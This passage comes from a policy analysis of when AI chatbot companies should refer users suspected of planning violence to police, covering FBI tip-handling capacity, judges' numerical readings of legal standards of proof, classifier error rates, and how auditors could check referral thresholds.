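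Even a tip that the police act on may not prevent an attack. In November 2016 the FBI assessed Esteban Santiago, identified severe mental health problems and referred him to local police, who took him to a psychiatric hospital. Two months later he killed five people in Fort Lauderdale. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020) describes his case and several others in which the FBI had closed its file on a future attacker. Because these are all failures, they can't show how often referrals succeed, but they are a reason not to assume that q is near 100%.

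### How many tips the police can assess

The FBI's tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 e-mail tips in 2017 with just over 160 staff, according to Bowdich. If those staff had spent all their working time on tips, each tip would have received about 11 minutes. The volume has stayed close to that level. The FBI told The Washington Times (2024) that it received an average of 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day.

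An earlier review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the public sent about 219,000 tips in fiscal year 2006, from which the FBI recorded just over 2,800 terrorist threats and suspicious incidents for investigators to follow up. That is about one for every 78 tips, although tips about other crimes may have gone elsewhere.

OpenAI's referrals, at roughly 800 a year, would add less than one tip for every 1,800 the FBI already receives. A company that forwarded a million raw flags would increase the FBI's total by two-thirds. Investigating tips takes more work than receiving them. Suppose a full investigation, with record checks, interviews and a visit, takes 20 hours. The 776 accounts that passed both reviews in the example would need about nine full-time officers, and the 10,720 that passed only the first would need about 130. The million raw flags would need about 12,000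 officers.

When investigators have no time to spare, each new case displaces another, so the threshold depends on the least promising case they would otherwise have investigated. If the police can investigate 800 cases and 2,000 exceed the 4.8% threshold, they should take the strongest 800 and leave the rest to crisis teams. To rank the cases, they need companies to send their probability estimates along with the chats. Fifty referrals in one day are also harder to handle than 50 in a month, because FBI guidance from January 2019 gives field offices 24 hours to assess and deal with a threat to life.

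False alarms can also make investigators less careful. An internal FBI review in 2016 found "investigative desensitization" among field offices, because so many of their terrorism cases were hoaxes, malicious accusations or reports about people with mental health problems. If 19 wrong referrals made officers less careful with the 20th, and q fell from 20% to 10% as a result, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 9%. A company would then have to stop referring cases that met the old threshold but not the new one.

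In 2017 the FBI reexamined the terrorism assessments it had closed between 2014 and 2016 and found that 6% needed more work. Field offices left nearly 40% of those untouched for 18 months. When the FBI reviewed this backlog, it decided that two-thirds of the cases did need further investigation, and some led to new investigations.

### What the law requires before police act

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) sets out how much evidence American law requires for different government actions. To stop someone briefly or pat them down for weapons, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which must rest on specific facts rather than a hunch. An arrest or a search requires probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

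Judges usually decline to attach percentages to legal standards such as probable cause, which the Supreme Court has called "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages." In that ruling, the court allowed police to arrest all three occupants of a car in which they had found cocaine. If the drugs belonged to only one occupant, two of the three arrests were mistakes, so probable cause can apparently be lower than 50%.

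*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 judges answered when researchers asked them to put numbers on legal standards. Nearly all the judges were from state trial courts, and they had attended training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief stop or pat-down | 42% |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% |
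| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Ending parental rights | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% |

Respondents disagreed widely about the standards the police use most. For reasonable suspicion, the standard deviation was 22.5 points, so answers as far apart as 20% and 65% were not unusual. In a 1982 survey of federal judges, McCauliff found lower averages for reasonable suspicion (31%) and probable cause (45.5%), but almost the same average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

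A referral at 5% is far below all of these figures. The standards limit what the police may do, not what a company may tell them, so the referral can be lawful even though a search based on it alone would not be. Officers can still ask the person to talk, but it makes sense to check their own records first. A record of guns or violence, which multiplied the odds by ten in the earlier example, would raise the probability from 5% to about 34%, close to the judges' figures for reasonable suspicion.

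These standards also treat H differently from the rule. The law requires more evidence for a worse intrusion, but it doesn't let the police arrest someone on a 1% suspicion because the suspected crime is a massacre. The rule has no such fixed minimum. A high classifier score wouldn't be enough either, because probable cause requires specific facts about the particular person, such as a written threat, and belonging to a group of which 40% are dangerous isn't such a fact.

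*Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013) notes that a flexible standard lets officers use their experience, but argues that in some cases imprecision has almost no advantages. A software flag seems to be such a case, because it doesn't come from an officer's experience and the company can count how often such flags turn out to be right.

Companies haven't quantified their standards. OpenAI (2026) uses much the same emergency test as the Stored Communications Act when deciding whether to give user data to the police without legal process. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests from governments and disclosed data in response to one. It didn't publish its reasons, so the refusals could reflect a high threshold or badly prepared requests.

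### The error rates a company would need

Reviewers have to supply whatever part of the required likelihood ratio the software doesn't. For 1,000 planners among a billion users, the table assumes that the software catches 90% of the planners and reviewers keep 64% of those, which leaves 576.

| Precision of referrals | Harmless people referred a year | Review ratio needed if software wrongly flags 0.1% | If it wrongly flags 0.01% |
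|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,944 | 58 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 576 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 90% | 64 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

An average precision of 5% is a poor target for a company that wants every referral to have at least a 5% chance of being real. If half of the referrals had a 9% chance and half had a 1% chance, the average would be 5%, but half of the referrals would fall below the company's threshold.

The calculation can also start from the reviewers. Suppose the first reviewer has the assumed ratio of 80, while the specialist only matches the Virginia school teams, whose ratio was at most about 12. Together they multiply the odds by 960. The software could then wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless users to reach 50% precision, or about 0.01% to reach 90%. For 5% precision it could flag 1.6%, but that would be 16 million people, and the first review would need about 1,600 staff. At low precision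 targets, staffing therefore limits how many people the software can flag before the target does.

The base rate matters more than any of these choices. With the 0.1% software, 50% precision would require a review ratio of about 11,000 if 100 of the billion users were planners (the low estimate), but only 22 if 50,000 were (the high estimate). A company that reports everyone who threatens a former partner can therefore meet a target that a company looking only for mass shooters would have no realistic chance of meeting. A regulator should set separate targets for the two.

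### A state that searches every provider

Suppose a country has 100 million chatbot users, 100 of whom are planners, and everyone uses three chatbots. The state orders each provider to run software with a false positive rate of 0.1% and collects all the flags. If errors at the three providers were independent, at least one provider would flag about 300,000 harmless people, three times as many as a single provider would. Only one provider can detect a planner who confides in only one chatbot, so the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 900 to 300.

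Errors wouldn't be fully independent, since all three systems may flag the same horror writer. This overlap would reduce the number of people flagged, but an official who treated the flags as separate evidence would see three reasons to suspect that writer.

A state should also have to meet a higher target. Users can't avoid a search that covers every provider by switching companies, and the state can arrest people it flags. One reasonable requirement is that officials not learn a user's name until the case reaches probable cause, which the judges put at about 50% on average. Reviewers would then need a ratio of about 3,300, nearly 60 times what a company needs for 5% precision with the same software. If they could reach only 1,111, each provider's software would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.03%.

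An advantage of searching every company's logs is that the state could see when a man banned by one company resumed the same conversation with another, which no single company can see. The state could also require flags from two companies. If errors were independent, only about 300 harmless people would have two flags, but the state would miss every planner who used only one chatbot for the plan. Companies could get much of the same benefit, without giving the state everybody's flags, by warning one another about users they had banned for planning violence. A wrongly banned user would then lose several chatbots at once, so sharing a ban should require stronger evidence than imposing one.

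### An audit that could check the numbers

A company's claim to meet any of these targets is worth little unless outsiders can test it. Random samples of unflagged chats would almost never include a planner, so auditors should also sample the cases that reviewers dismissed. The next table shows how many planners an auditor would expect in a sample of 2,000 accounts dismissed at each stage of the sequential review example.

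| Accounts | Total | Planners among them | Planners expected in a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 999 million | 100 | 0.0002 |
| Dismissed by the first reviewer | 990,180 | 180 | 0.4 |
| Dismissed by the specialist | 9,944 | 144 | 29 |

The auditor should therefore spend most of their reading time on cases that specialists dismissed. A sample of unflagged chats can still expose a gross failure, such as software that misses explicit threats in Portuguese. But finding no threats in 10,000 random accounts would show only that fewer than about 0.03% of accounts contain one, which could still mean 300,000 accounts on a service with a billion.

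A second detection system, built by somebody else, can help estimate what the first one missed. Suppose the company's software finds 90 accounts that auditors agree meet the written standard for referral, the second system finds 80 such accounts, and 72 appear on both lists. The company's software found 72 of the second system's 80, or 90%. If it finds the same share of all such accounts, there are about 100 and it missed ten. This estimate of missed accounts will be too low if both systems tend to miss the same kind of conversation, such as plans presented as fiction, so auditors should also plant test conversations of that kind.

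Auditors need to choose the cases at random, because a company that selects its own sample can produce a reassuring audit even if every statement in it is true. When the FBI reexamined its closed assessments, headquarters staff were supposed to check at least 10% of them but could pick which ones. One manager told the Inspector General that he had chosen "easy" and "less complex" cases. Another found discrepancies at one office, looked further, and found a variety of additional deficiencies.

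Reading unflagged chats intrudes on people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. People already read ChatGPT prompts to improve the models, and Cox found that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. This kind of exposure would therefore not be new, but that is not an argument in its favor. The auditor should see chats without names or contact details, and should have a way to alert the company if a chat describes an attack about to happen.

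Both referrals and the cases the company dismissed need follow-up for at least a year. Some FBI offices reran database checks on people whose assessments they had properly closed, and reopened a few cases. The FBI's lawyers had advised against these checks on civil liberties grounds. An auditor could avoid most of this problem by getting the names of people charged with serious violence from the police and checking whether the company had ever flagged and dismissed them. The police would then learn nothing about dismissed users who hurt no one.

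Auditors should test whether a company is keeping to a 5% threshold by examining its weakest referrals. Suppose reviewers gave each of 400 referred users a 5% to 10% chance of having dangerous intent. If those estimates were accurate, investigators should find independent evidence of intent for roughly 20 to 40 of them. If they found it for only four, the true share would probably be between 0.3% and 2.5%, and the company would be sending police to people who fell below its threshold. OpenAI makes only about 800 referrals a year, so collecting 400 borderline cases could take several years unless auditors pooled them from several companies.

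The company shouldn't be able to fire the auditors, and they should publish the pass mark before they see any results. The consequence of failing should fit the ladder of actions. If 1% of a company's borderline referrals turned out to be real, it could keep its cautious replies, crisis numbers and human reading, but would have to raise its referral threshold until a new sample passed. If the auditors found that specialists had dismissed many cases with a 10% chance of being real, the company would have to lower the threshold.
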